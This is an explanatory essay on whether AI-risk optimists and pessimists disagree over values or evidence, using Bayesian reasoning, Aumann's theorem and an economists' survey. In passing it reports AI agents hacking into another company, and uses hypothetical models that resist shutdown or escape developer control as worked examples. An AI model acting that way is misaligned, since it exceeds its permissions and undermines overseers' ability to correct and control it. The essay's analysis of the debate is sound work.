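# Do AI risk optimists and pessimists differ in values or in evidence? Tests that could tell, and their results

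## Two explanations of the disagreement and what each predicts

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems bring about human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization. People have debated it since at least the 1990s, and many researchers and executives now sum up their view in one number, the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe, which they call p(doom). The numbers cover almost the whole scale. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, estimates 99%, while Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, believes the probability is effectively zero, as Field (2025) noted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*

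*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) lists estimates that vary just as widely. Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%. LeCun calls any figure a wild guess but considers doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Elon Musk says around 20%, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, says 10% to 25%, and the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton says 10% to 20%. Hinton added that people who offer such numbers are "just giving you their gut feeling".

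Less famous researchers also disagree widely. Since 2016, the research group AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish AI papers. Kauk (2026) calculated in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of 1,321 answers to one question in the 2023 round ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The next round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). About a quarter of the researchers in that round put the risk at 25% or more.

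People with high estimates of AI risk (the concerned) and people with low ones (the skeptics) disagree widely, even though most of the relevant papers and systems are open to both. One possible explanation is that they care about different things. A value-driven disagreement would remain even if both sides had the same credences (the probabilities they assign to claims), because they rank outcomes or weigh errors differently. The other possible explanation is that the disagreement is evidence-driven, meaning that the two sides have different information or interpret it differently. Experiments and shared data can shrink an evidence-driven disagreement, whereas people who want different things have to bargain, vote or compromise.

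The contrast between values and evidence omits some sources of disagreement. Two people with the same values and the same information may still start from different credences, or follow different epistemic standards, meaning rules for what counts as evidence and how much weight to give it.

### Credences, evidence and utility

A prior is the credence a person holds before taking a given piece of evidence into account. The likelihood ratio of that evidence is how much more probable the observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' theorem connects them, and the arithmetic is easiest in odds, where a probability of 5% becomes 1 to 19:

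new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the summer of 2026 a swarm of 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Suppose two people know about this break-in, and both previously thought there was a 5% chance that humans would eventually lose control of AI. One thinks such a break-in is four times as probable in a world where humans lose control as in a world where they keep it. Her odds rise from 1:19 to 4:19, which raises her credence to about 17%. The other agrees with the optimists in the same article that people, companies and governments have fixed most predicted disasters, including the Y2K bug, as the problems emerged. He expects some early accidents in either world, so his likelihood ratio is close to 1 and he stays at 5%. They have the same information,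 but their disagreement is still evidence-driven because they differ over what the event shows.

The same formula shows how large the gap is at the extremes. Moving from 1% to 99%, or from odds of 1:99 to 99:1, takes a combined likelihood ratio of about 9,800. Ten independent observations with a ratio of 2.5 each would nearly produce it. But it is hard to believe that Yampolskiy has seen ten such observations and LeCun none of them, so most of the gap between them must come from differences in how they read the information, in their priors or in their values.

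Utility is a number for how good or bad a person judges an outcome to be. For each action, a person who maximizes expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products, then picks the action with the highest total. In theory, this separates the two explanations, because beliefs determine the probabilities and values determine the utilities.

### Where values can enter

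Values most obviously affect how people rank outcomes. Someone who counts the people who would otherwise have lived in later centuries will judge extinction far worse than someone who counts only people alive today. People can also disagree about the downsides of caution. Field warns that skepticism about AI safety could be catastrophic and that undue alarmism could mean missed opportunities, and each person has to decide how much weight to give each of these. According to the Los Angeles Times, some industry leaders oppose guardrails that would slow development because they want the United States to control the most powerful models. They see a serious downside to slowing down, whatever they think of the risk.

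Values also determine how a person weighs false alarms against missed dangers. Philosophers of science call the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. The claim that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient needs firmer support than the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously considered the question. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and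 Values in Science*, drew on Carl Hempel's argument that nobody can write an adequate rule for accepting hypotheses without assigning a value to each of four outcomes: accepting a true hypothesis, rejecting a false one, accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. Douglas applied this to animal studies of whether dioxins cause cancer. For any given test, a stricter standard of statistical significance reduces false positives but increases false negatives. In the AI debate, a false positive would mean holding back a safe technology, and a false negative would mean building an unsafe one.

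Inductive risk applies most clearly to verdicts, such as "AI is an extinction threat". Hempel held that value judgments neither support nor undermine the hypothesis itself. Douglas agreed, but added that the consequences of error also bear on earlier choices, such as those of method and background assumptions. Rudner's critics said that scientists could avoid value judgments by reporting only how probable a hypothesis is and leaving others to accept or reject it. He replied that reporting a probability of p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which requires the same kind of decision. His reply has some force for p(doom), which people guess more than calculate. Someone worried about complacency may round a vague feeling up to 10%, and someone worried about panic may round it down to 5%, but such rounding cannot plausibly turn 1% into 99%.

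People who hold similar probabilities can sound much further apart when they state their views in words instead of numbers. The Los Angeles Times reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" and put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Someone who put the chance at 12% could truthfully write that AI will probably not kill all humans, and readers would take the two statements for opposite views.

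People who give a p(doom) also differ in what they count as a catastrophe. Scribner points out that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines extinction as no living member of the species remaining, so neither the death of billions nor the collapse of civilization would by itself count. The AI Impacts question is broader and covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and Portfolio cautions readers against treating the answers as probabilities of extinction.

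Suppose two people agree that the chance of extinction is 3% and the chance of permanent disempowerment without extinction is 12%. One reports a p(doom) of 3% and the other 15%, because only the second counts disempowerment as doom. Part of that gap comes from defining the term differently. The rest comes from values, because someone who counts both outcomes as doom has judged them comparably bad. The word "similarly" in the survey question leaves that judgment to each respondent.

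Differences in time limits and conditions also make estimates hard to compare. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites an estimate of approximately 50% from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with no stated time horizon. It also cites a reported estimate of 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams could still have a low overall estimate if he expects regulation. But differences of definition explain only part of the spread, since the researchers in the 2023 survey all answered a question with the same wording and their answers still ranged from 0% to more than 70%.

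Finally, people may believe what they hope or what they fear. Rudner considered the argument that science involves value judgments because each scientist is a "mass of predilections" that must influence their work. He found it weak, because everyone agrees that scientists should minimize this influence, but its description of how people behave may still be correct. A researcher whose career depends on AI has a motive to think it safe, and someone who has warned about it for twenty years has a motive to think the warnings justified. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, describes a broader version of this idea, that people interpret evidence through different worldviews and moral foundations, as the common explanation of disputes over risks to society.

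Wishful and fearful belief, in which people's values influence the probabilities they assign, fits neither definition well. The disagreement would disappear if people assigned the same probabilities, so it is not strictly value-driven. Yet the probabilities differ because of values, not evidence. Detecting this requires measuring people's values separately and checking whether their probabilities vary with them.

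### An example with numbers

Consider a precaution such as a compulsory safety test that delays every new AI model by some months. Let C be its cost, L the loss if a catastrophe happens, p the probability of that catastrophe, and f the share of the risk that the precaution removes. The precaution prevents an expected loss of p × f × L, so it is worth taking if

p × f × L > C

or, after dividing both sides by f × L, if p is greater than 1 / (f × L/C). The ratio L/C expresses how many times worse the catastrophe is than the precaution, and it is here that values have most of their influence.

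Ana and Ben both hold that p is 10% and f is 0.5. Ana puts L/C at 100. By her estimate, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5 times its cost, so she supports it. Ben thinks the delay very costly and the catastrophe less final than Ana does, and he puts L/C at 5. By his estimate, the precaution prevents an expected loss of only a quarter of its cost, so he opposes it. Ana would support it at any p above 2%, and Ben only above 40%. Because they have the same credences, their disagreement is value-driven.

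Carl shares Ana's L/C of 100 and her f of 0.5 and disagrees with her only about p, which he puts at 1%. He estimates that the precaution would prevent an expected loss of half its cost, so he opposes it too. A single observation with a likelihood ratio slightly above 2 would raise his p past the 2% threshold.

Evidence could also change Ben's position without changing his values. A likelihood ratio of more than 6 would raise his credence from 10% to above 40%, and he would support the precaution. If Ana and Ben share the same p, they disagree about the precaution only when p is between 2% and 40%. The median answers in both rounds of the AI Impacts survey fall in this range, so two researchers who gave the median answer but had Ana's and Ben's values would disagree about what to do.

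A pollster who asked only about the precaution would put Ben and Carl in the same camp, and one who asked only for p would put Ana and Ben together. Both questions are needed to tell the three apart, and even then the answers can mislead. Dana agrees with Ana that p is 10% and L/C is 100, but she expects developers in other countries to carry on regardless, so she puts f at 0.05. She opposes the precaution because the expected loss it prevents is only half its cost. She and Ana disagree about an empirical question, how well the precaution works, but a pollster who saw them give the same probability and prefer different policies might conclude that their values differ. The cost C also has an empirical part, such as how much economic growth a delay would forfeit.

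The rule does not cover people who refuse any risk of extinction, whatever the benefit. For them L is unlimited, the threshold is zero, and the size of p does not affect the decision.

### Four signatures

A signature is an observable pattern that one explanation predicts more strongly than the other. The table lists four signatures and another possible cause of each.

| Signature | If the disagreement is value-driven | If the disagreement is evidence-driven | What else could produce the result |
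|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence after both sides share their evidence | Little convergence: there was no gap in credences to close, or hopes and fears keep the credences apart | Probabilities move toward each other | Different priors can prevent convergence between people with the same values |
| Agreement in conditional forecasts | Both sides agree on the overall probability too, or, where hopes and fears shape belief, they stay apart whatever they suppose | Both sides give similar probabilities once they suppose the same events, and differ over how probable those events are | People who read the same event differently will disagree even on the supposition that it happens |
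| Probabilities and policy preferences coming apart | People with the same probability favor different policies | People with the same probability favor much the same policies | Different views of how well a policy works or what it costs |
| Correlation with measured values | Probabilities or policy preferences follow people's values | Little correlation among people with the same information | Profession and social circle can shape both values and beliefs |

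Convergence is the most intuitive of the four predictions, and the hardest to interpret when it doesn't happen. Participants may need more time to absorb the evidence than an exercise allows, and people who share all their evidence can rationally keep disagreeing if their priors differ.

A conditional forecast is the probability of an outcome given that another event happens. Suppose that Ana and Carl both think a catastrophe has a probability of 30% if some AI system escapes its developer's control before 2030, and 1% if none does. Ana puts the chance of such an escape at 60%, so her total is 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 1%, or 18.4%. Carl puts it at 5%, so his total is about 2.5%. They disagree only about whether an escape will happen, which both can watch for, and by 2030 one of them will have been much closer to the truth. If instead they gave very different probabilities under every supposition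 anyone could think of, no observation they could name in advance would settle their disagreement.

A survey that measures people's values can't easily establish whether those values affect their estimates of AI risk. Suppose people who score high on a scale of caution also give high probabilities of catastrophe. Their caution may have raised their estimates, or they may have grown more cautious after becoming convinced of the danger. The caution and the high estimates may also both come from the people they spend time with.

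### When a signature is diagnostic

A result supports one explanation only to the extent that it was more probable under that explanation than under the other. The likelihood ratio again measures this, with the explanations now in place of the hypothesis. A signature is diagnostic if its probability differs markedly between the two explanations.

Suppose that researchers bring the concerned and the skeptics together for several weeks to exchange evidence, and the gap in their probabilities persists. Someone who thinks values drive the disagreement might have expected this with probability 0.9. But someone who thinks evidence drives it could easily have expected it with probability 0.8, because little will have happened in the world in a few weeks to decide the question. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.1, so an observer who had thought the two explanations equally probable would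 move only from 50% to 53% in favor of values. Four independent results of this strength, all pointing the same way, would bring the observer only to about 62%. A single result with probability 0.8 under one explanation and 0.2 under the other has a ratio of 4 and would bring the observer to 80%.

The same exercise would have been more informative if the gap had closed. Under the probabilities just assumed, the gap had a 0.1 chance of closing if the disagreement is value-driven and a 0.2 chance if it is evidence-driven. Seeing it close would therefore have moved an undecided observer to 67% confidence in the evidence-driven explanation.

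These ratios depend on which explanations the observer compares. Suppose the exercise ran for years and important events occurred during it, so that people who differed only in their information would still disagree with probability 0.3. Continued disagreement would then favor the values explanation over the information explanation by a ratio of 3. If people with the same values but different priors would still disagree with probability 0.85, the ratio favoring the values explanation over the priors explanation would be only about 1.06.

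## Why people who share evidence can still disagree without differing in values

In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that two people who reason correctly from the same starting point cannot "agree to disagree" about a matter of fact. If real people met the conditions of his theorem, the concerned and the skeptics could not keep different estimates of AI risk for long after comparing them. A remaining gap would be a sign that someone was not aiming only for accuracy, probably because of their hopes or fears. But the conditions are hard to meet, and when one of them fails, people who want the same things can keep disagreeing.

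### Aumann's agreement theorem

*Are Disagreements Honest?*, by the economists Cowen and Hanson (2004), illustrates the idea with a story. John and Mary hear a noise, look out of different windows and see the same car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. If Mary believes that John is honest and would think what she thinks if he had seen what she saw, then his opinion is evidence about the car. She has no reason to give her own glimpse more weight just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, she may give her glimpse more weight, but then John should also give hers more weight.

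John and Mary meet the two main assumptions of the theorem. They have a common prior, meaning that they would assign the same credences if they had the same information. Their credences are also common knowledge, which means each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

The proof starts with a list of all possible states of the world, each with its prior probability. John's information sorts the states into groups. He knows which group contains the true state, but he cannot tell the states within that group apart. His credence in a claim is the share of that group's probability that belongs to states where the claim is true. Mary's information sorts the same states into different groups.

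Now take the smallest set of states that contains the true one and is made up both of whole groups of John's and of whole groups of Mary's. Call it M. If it is common knowledge that John's credence is x, his credence must be x in every one of his groups inside M. In each group, the states where the claim is true therefore have x times the group's probability. Adding up the groups gives

P(claim is true and state is in M) = x × P(M)

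If Mary's credence is y, the same steps with her groups give y × P(M) for the same quantity. So x equals y.

This argument does not involve utilities. Even if John badly wants the car to be a Ford, he must still agree with Mary as long as his wishes do not affect his credences.

In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof relies on beyond the two in his statement of the theorem. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' theorem, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it, and that nobody updates on a falsehood.

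### Reaching agreement by exchanging estimates

In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Herakles Polemarchakis proved that two people with a common prior can reach common knowledge of their credences by taking turns stating them. Each person takes the other's latest credence into account before stating a new one. If the number of possible states is finite, the credences stop changing after a finite number of rounds, and the two people then agree without either having to describe any evidence.

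Conversations that lead to agreement can take a very strange path. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) gives a method for constructing such conversations, which this small example uses. There are 36 equally likely cases. Mary has seen either file X or file Y, and John has seen either file 1 or file 2.

| Number of cases | Mary's file | John's file | The claim is |
|---|---|---|---|
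| 3 | X | 1 | true |
| 1 | X | 1 | false |
| 8 | Y | 1 | false |
| 24 | Y | 2 | true |

Mary has seen file X and John has seen file 1. Mary speaks first and says 75%, because the claim is true in 3 of the 4 cases with file X. She would have said the same with file Y (24 of 32 cases), so John learns nothing. He says 25%, because the claim is true in 3 of the 12 cases with file 1. He would have said 100% with file 2, so Mary can tell from this that he has seen file 1. She would now drop to 0% if she had seen Y, but she has seen X, so she says 75% again. John can then tell that she has seen X, and he moves to 75%.

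A listener who heard only 75%, 25% and 75% would probably take Mary for a dogmatist. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved more generally that any finite exchange of credences can begin a rational conversation, as long as nobody claims certainty. Two people can even repeat their differing credences for any finite number of rounds before they suddenly agree. A few rounds without convergence are therefore only weak evidence that someone is being dogmatic.

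Agreement need not take long, though. Cowen and Hanson cite a result by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson that any two people who meet the assumptions have less than a 10% chance of disagreeing by more than 10% after exchanging about a thousand bits of information. According to *Agreeing to disagree politically*, two people need around 1/ε² messages to come within ε of each other, or about 400 messages for a gap of five percentage points, regardless of how much each of them knows. But the calculation assumes that the messages are the only new information, and in a debate about AI, new incidents and models keep arriving while people talk.

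People also learn less from exchanging estimates than from exchanging evidence. *We Can't Disagree Forever*, a forum review named after the 1982 paper, gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die that the other cannot see. Each thinks there is a 1 in 6 chance that the numbers match, and knows that the other thinks so. They could repeat "1 in 6" forever without learning anything, but if Alice says she rolled a 6, Bob knows whether they match. Similarly, two people who settle on the same p(doom) after comparing numbers may still know nothing about each other's reasons.

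### Merging of opinions

Both of these results need a common prior. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins (1962) dropped that assumption and supposed that two people observe the same endless stream of data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains that their predictions about the rest of the stream will eventually merge, provided that neither person gave zero probability to anything the other considered possible. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarized the theorem by saying that all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree given enough common data.

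In the simplest case, the two people also agree on the likelihood ratio of each observation. Suppose one person gives a 1% probability to humans losing control of AI and another gives 20%, and both think a certain kind of incident is three times as probable if humans will lose control. After one incident, they are at about 3% and 43%. The gap has roughly doubled, from 19 percentage points to 40, even though they agree on how strong the evidence is. After ten independent incidents, both are above 99.8%. The second person's odds remain about 25 times the first's throughout, but near certainty a factor of 25 in the odds hardly changes the probability.

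The gap between two people's risk estimates can widen in percentage points even when they read the evidence the same way, and it can take a lot of evidence for their estimates to merge. Nobody can observe ten losses of control to check how often the warning signs were right, so people in the AI debate have to rely on indirect evidence such as evaluations, and they can disagree about what that evidence means.

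### One report, two conclusions

Eva and Frank have the same values, and both put the probability that humans will lose control of AI at 20%. Both would support a pause in development if it rose above 25%. Then an evaluator reports that a new AI model resists being shut down.

Eva gives the report a likelihood ratio of 3, which moves her odds from 1:4 to 3:4 and raises her credence to about 43%. Frank thinks that such reports come mostly from worlds with vigilant evaluators, who are a large part of how humans keep control. So he gives the report a likelihood ratio of 0.5, which moves his odds from 1:4 to 1:8 and lowers his credence to about 11%.

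The table gives one set of background beliefs that would produce these two ratios. In each world, the probability of a report is the probability that the model resists shutdown multiplied by the probability that an evaluator would catch and report it.

| | Eva | Frank |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control: model resists × evaluator reports it | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| Humans keep control: model resists × evaluator reports it | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 |
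| Likelihood ratio of a report | 3 | 0.5 |

Eva believes that evaluators are equally good in the safer world and the more dangerous one, and that models rarely resist shutdown in the safer one. Frank believes that models at this stage would resist in either world if someone tested them hard enough, so he learns more about the testers than about the model from a report of resistance.

Eva now supports the pause and Frank opposes it. More reports of the same kind would drive them further apart. If both treat the reports as independent, three reports would move Eva to 87% and Frank to 3%.

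Data on evaluators could bring their credences closer together. If a study convinced both that evaluators are equally likely to catch resistance in either world, Frank's likelihood ratio would rise to 1 and his credence would return to 20%, while Eva's would stay at 43%. They would then disagree only about how often models resist shutdown in worlds where humans keep control, which is also an empirical question.

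Eva and Frank had the same credence in the main claim, but they did not have a common prior in Aumann's sense, since they started with different credences about evaluators and models. In *Belief Polarization Is Not Always Irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) studied how such differences can lead to belief polarization, in which two people with opposing views see the same data and both become more confident in their own view. If the data depend only on whether the hypothesis is true, and both people agree on how likely the data are in each case, Bayes' theorem moves them in the same direction. But if the data also depend on something else, such as the quality of the testing, people with different beliefs about that factor can correctly move in opposite directions. Jern, Chang and Kemp found that this accounts for some results in earlier psychological studies that other researchers had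 taken as evidence of irrationality.

More data will not necessarily bring people to agree. The usual theorems about learning assume that people know how probable each signal is under each hypothesis. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) found that even vanishingly small uncertainty about these probabilities can leave people with substantially different beliefs after infinitely many signals.

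Suppose that Eva and Frank read an endless series of evaluations, and 35% of them report that a model resisted shutdown. All they learn from the series is that frequency. What they conclude from it depends on how probable each of them thought it would be if humans lose control, and how probable if humans keep it. If both were nearly sure that the frequency would be about 60% in the first case and about 20% in the second, then 35% is a surprise in either case. The likelihood ratio is now one tiny probability divided by another, and Eva and Frank may never have had a reason to agree about such unlikely results. They will make the same predictions about the next thousand evaluations and still disagree about the danger. This outcome is not inevitable, since Acemoglu and colleagues also worked out the conditions under which a small uncertainty leaves only a small disagreement.

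### Can rational people have different priors?

If Eva and Frank got their different background beliefs from experience, they can tell each other about it, and their disagreement comes down to a difference in information. If not, they have different priors, and it is controversial whether rational people can have different priors.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argued that people who share evidence usually can't rationally hold different beliefs. People who learned that an experimenter had altered their brain to make them believe fleas sing would have good reason to drop the belief. Hanson extended this reasoning to every prior by asking what people should think about how they came to have it. He defined a pre-prior as the credences a person would have before finding out who received which prior. His condition of pre-rationality requires a person's prior to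 equal their pre-prior updated on that information.

Suppose that one gene gives people a prior of 40% for an AI catastrophe and another gives them 10%. A sister inherits the first and her brother the second. She accepts that genes are assigned at random, independently of how dangerous AI is. Learning which gene she received therefore gives her no evidence about AI, and her credence should stay at its pre-prior value, say 25%, whichever gene it was. Pre-rationality therefore rules out both 40% and 10%.

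To keep her 40%, the sister would have to believe that she was more likely to receive the pessimistic gene if AI is in fact dangerous, and that her brother's gene tracked the danger only to the extent that it varied with hers. Hanson's own example has two astronomers with the same data who disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Each must think that his own prior, but not the other's, would have been different if the universe had been different. Hanson's later blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* describes this as believing that "my prior had special origins". Ordinary genetics gives nobody a reason to believe this, and he thought the same of the usual theories of how children pick up beliefs from their culture.

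Not everyone accepts Hanson's argument. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a post that recommends his paper, describes it as "not clearly right". Cowen and Hanson report that some theorists treat a prior like a utility function, as a description of how someone thinks and chooses that can't be correct or incorrect. The argument also allows people to have different priors if they disagree about where those priors came from, an exception mentioned in the paper's title. For example, an engineer and a philosopher might each believe that their own training produces better instincts about new technology.

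If priors are like utility functions, the line between beliefs and values becomes harder to draw. Someone who maximizes expected utility acts on the products of probabilities and utilities, so raising a probability and lowering the matching utility can leave every choice the same. In the precaution rule p × f × L > C, a person with a p of 10% and an L of 100 makes the same decision as someone with a p of 1% and an L of 1,000. An observer can't tell from their choices alone whether they differ in how likely they think the outcome is or in how much they care about it. Hanson replied that people usually mean different things when they call an event improbable and when they call it unimportant.

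### Ambiguous evidence and distrust

Two people who have read the same documents do not necessarily have the same evidence. Kelly (2008), in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, considered people who examine studies that contradict their views more closely than studies that support them. They find more flaws in the unwelcome studies, and the flaws may be real. If a skeptic and a concerned reader both read the same two papers about AI risk this way, the skeptic will know of more problems with the alarming paper and the concerned reader more problems with the reassuring one. Each may then have a reasonable opinion given what they have noticed. The remedy is for them to exchange lists of the flaws they found.

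Dorst's *Rational Polarization* (2023) drops the assumption that people can always tell what their evidence supports. It calls evidence ambiguous when the rational response to it is not obvious. For example, a string of letters with gaps may or may not form a word. Someone who finds a word knows there is one, but someone who doesn't has weaker and more ambiguous evidence, because they may have missed it. Dorst proved that people who respond to such evidence in ways they expect to make them more accurate can still predict which way their opinions will drift, and his word-search experiment supports this. Searching for a flaw in an argument is similar. People who look for flaws only in the other side's arguments can expect to become more confident in their own, even if every search makes them better informed.

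People may also distrust what the other side tells them. Lederman constructed cases in which two people have the same prior, reason correctly and know each other's credences, but still disagree because it is not common knowledge that they meet these conditions. So two people can disagree because neither can be sure that the other is honest and rational, even if both are.

Cowen and Hanson point out that small doubts of this kind permit only small disagreements. Suppose Eva has read a confidential report that raised her p(doom) from 20% to 43%, and Frank, who hasn't read it, now shares her background beliefs. If he trusted her completely, he would move to 43%. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that her estimate is worthless, he should move to about 41%. To stay below 25%, he would have to put that chance at nearly 80%. Distrust can therefore explain large gaps in p(doom) only if it is severe.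 A skeptic who regards warnings from AI companies as advertising may be that distrustful, and so may a concerned person who thinks those companies hide their accidents.

### The argument that most disagreement is not honest

Cowen and Hanson doubt that real disagreements are often as innocent as these examples. They call a disagreement honest if the people involved respect each other's abilities and each states their best estimate of the truth, and dishonest if it results mainly from people breaking standards of rationality that they profess and apply to others, which people can do without lying.

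They first argue against the easy excuses for disagreement. John and Mary need not know each other's exact credences for the argument to apply, as long as both are aware that John's is at least as high as Mary's. People who can suspect their own irrational impulses can correct for them, as a chief executive can correct for the biases of subordinates. Limited brainpower is a weak excuse too. *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?* (Hanson, 2003) considers people who have a common prior but can't do all the calculations. If they meet some simple consistency checks, they can disagree about the world only if they disagree to a similar degree about their average error, and private information about the world is irrelevant to that error.

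Cowen and Hanson's main evidence is that real disagreements are predictable. In the example with the files, John said 25% while Mary was at 75%. From his point of view, Mary's next answer would be 75% in 4 of the 12 remaining cases and 0% in the other 8. She would probably end up below him, but her average answer would still be his own 25%. Hanson proved that when two people meet the conditions, the one who has just spoken cannot expect the other's next estimate to be higher or lower than their own on average. Real people often can. If John says that the car is six years old and Mary says three, she can be fairly sure that his next estimate will still be above three. Cowen and Hanson add that laboratory experiments have found the same pattern.

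People who share evidence could still disagree because they have different priors. Cowen and Hanson think the main difference is that each person starts out believing that they reason better than others. In a survey they cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. People readily criticize this habit in others, which suggests that they consider it irrational, yet they keep it themselves.

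Cowen and Hanson also estimate how rare honest truth-seekers must be. Suppose that one in ten thousand of the world's two million academics understood the theory and lived by it, and that every academic had a thousand long conversations. About ten pairs of these truth-seekers should then have met, recognized each other and stopped having such disagreements. Cowen and Hanson know of no such pairs, apart from some relationships between leaders and followers. *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, a later defense of their view, concludes that because disagreements are predictable, at least one participant is acting as if they had a goal other than finding the truth.

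Much of this argument depends on the assumption of a common prior, as Cowen and Hanson acknowledge. They say readers need not worry about the conclusion if they are willing to accept self-favoring priors and stop criticizing other people for having them. Hanson's argument about the origins of priors is meant to make that position harder to hold, but people who reject pre-rationality can still hold it.

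Lederman replies that scientists who have debated for decades, and jurors who have sincerely discussed a long trial, represent "the greatest efforts humans can make to assess their evidence". If disagreement makes them irrational, it is hard to say who is rational. He prefers to give up the assumption that everyone's rationality is common knowledge. His reply is more a reason to look for a flaw in the argument than a refutation, since Cowen and Hanson are willing to conclude that almost nobody is rational.

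Cowen and Hanson treat predictable opinions as a sign that someone is wasting information. Dorst challenges this more directly by showing that rational people can have predictable opinions when their evidence is ambiguous, as evidence about future AI systems is. But his result concerns people predicting how their own opinions will change, and it does not by itself explain why they ignore what they learn from someone else's estimate.

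The political scientist John Bullock disputed the claim that partisans whose views fail to converge must be biased. He used formal models to show that Bayesians can learn without coming to agree, and concluded that disagreement among partisans "is never clear evidence of bias". His conclusion covers people who start with different beliefs and see the same facts. But it is harder to defend someone who ignores a well-informed opponent, especially after admitting that the opponent is just as capable.

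Even if Cowen and Hanson are right, the two sides may still have the same values. Two people who both overrate their own judgment can have identical goals, including the same wish to look clever. Their disagreement would be dishonest by this definition, but it wouldn't come from a difference in values.

### What persistence after sharing can show

If two people still disagree after sharing their evidence, at least one of the conditions for agreement must have failed, and any of them can fail between people with the same values. But if the exchange was long and frank enough for each side's facts to come out, continued disagreement can rule out the simplest evidence-based explanation, that the two sides differ only because each has facts the other lacks.

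Changes in two people's odds are more informative than the size of the remaining gap. If the two differ only in their prior for the main claim, their odds will differ by the same factor before and after they see the evidence, like the factor of 25 between the people who started at 1% and 20%. If the factor changes, they disagree about what the evidence shows. For example, Eva and Frank had equal odds before the shutdown report, but Eva's were six times as high as Frank's afterward.

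Asking people how they would have reacted if the evidence had gone the other way also helps. A Bayesian who becomes less worried on hearing a report must become more worried if no report comes. With the numbers in the table, silence from the evaluators would have lowered Eva's credence from 20% to about 14% and raised Frank's to about 28%. If Frank says that silence would have reassured him too, no prior and no theory about evaluators can justify both reactions, and wishful thinking becomes a much better explanation of his credence of 11%.

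## How values and evidence were separated in other fields

In 1953 the economist Milton Friedman argued that economists usually disagree about policy because they judge its effects differently. This evidence-driven explanation is easier to test in economics than in the AI debate, because economists have published many estimates of the effects of taxes and wage laws, while nobody has yet observed an AI catastrophe.

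### Estimates, values and policies in one survey

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba tested Friedman's claim with a survey in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies* (1998). In the summer of 1996 they wrote to specialists in labor economics and in public economics (the study of taxes and government spending) at 40 leading American research universities. They received replies from 65 labor economists (a 39% response rate) and 69 public economists (66%).

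The respondents rated how strongly they favored or opposed each of several policies on a scale from 0 to 100. They also gave their best estimates of quantities that bear on those policies, such as how much teenage employment changes when the minimum wage rises by 10%. Four more questions covered values: whether the federal government should redistribute more income, whether it should do so if redistribution did no economic damage, how to weigh equity against efficiency, and how to weigh social against individual responsibility.

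In the precaution rule, p × f × L > C, the estimates correspond to p and f, the values to L/C, and the policy opinions to the decision. Take two labor economists who both expect a higher minimum wage to cut teenage employment by 1%. If one favors the increase and the other opposes it, their estimates of job losses can't explain the disagreement, but their views on redistribution might. Now take two who agree about redistribution, one who expects no job losses and one who expects 5%. If Friedman was right, the second should like the increase much less. Fuchs and colleagues used regression, a statistical method, to make both comparisons across all respondents at once.

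The specialists disagreed widely about policy. At least 75% of respondents took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a higher gasoline tax. The table shows how strongly their answers were typically related, from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one).

| Median correlation between | Labor economists | Public economists |
|---|---|---|
| Values and policy opinions | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Estimates and policy opinions | 0.18 | 0.13 |
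| Estimates and the policies they should affect in theory | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Values and estimates | 0.18 | 0.15 |

The minimum wage is the clearest case. The labor economists disagreed about teenage job losses, with the middle half of their estimates ranging from 0% to 3%. But those estimates alone explained only about 2.5% of the variation in support for an increase. Values alone explained 51%, and adding the estimates did not increase that share.

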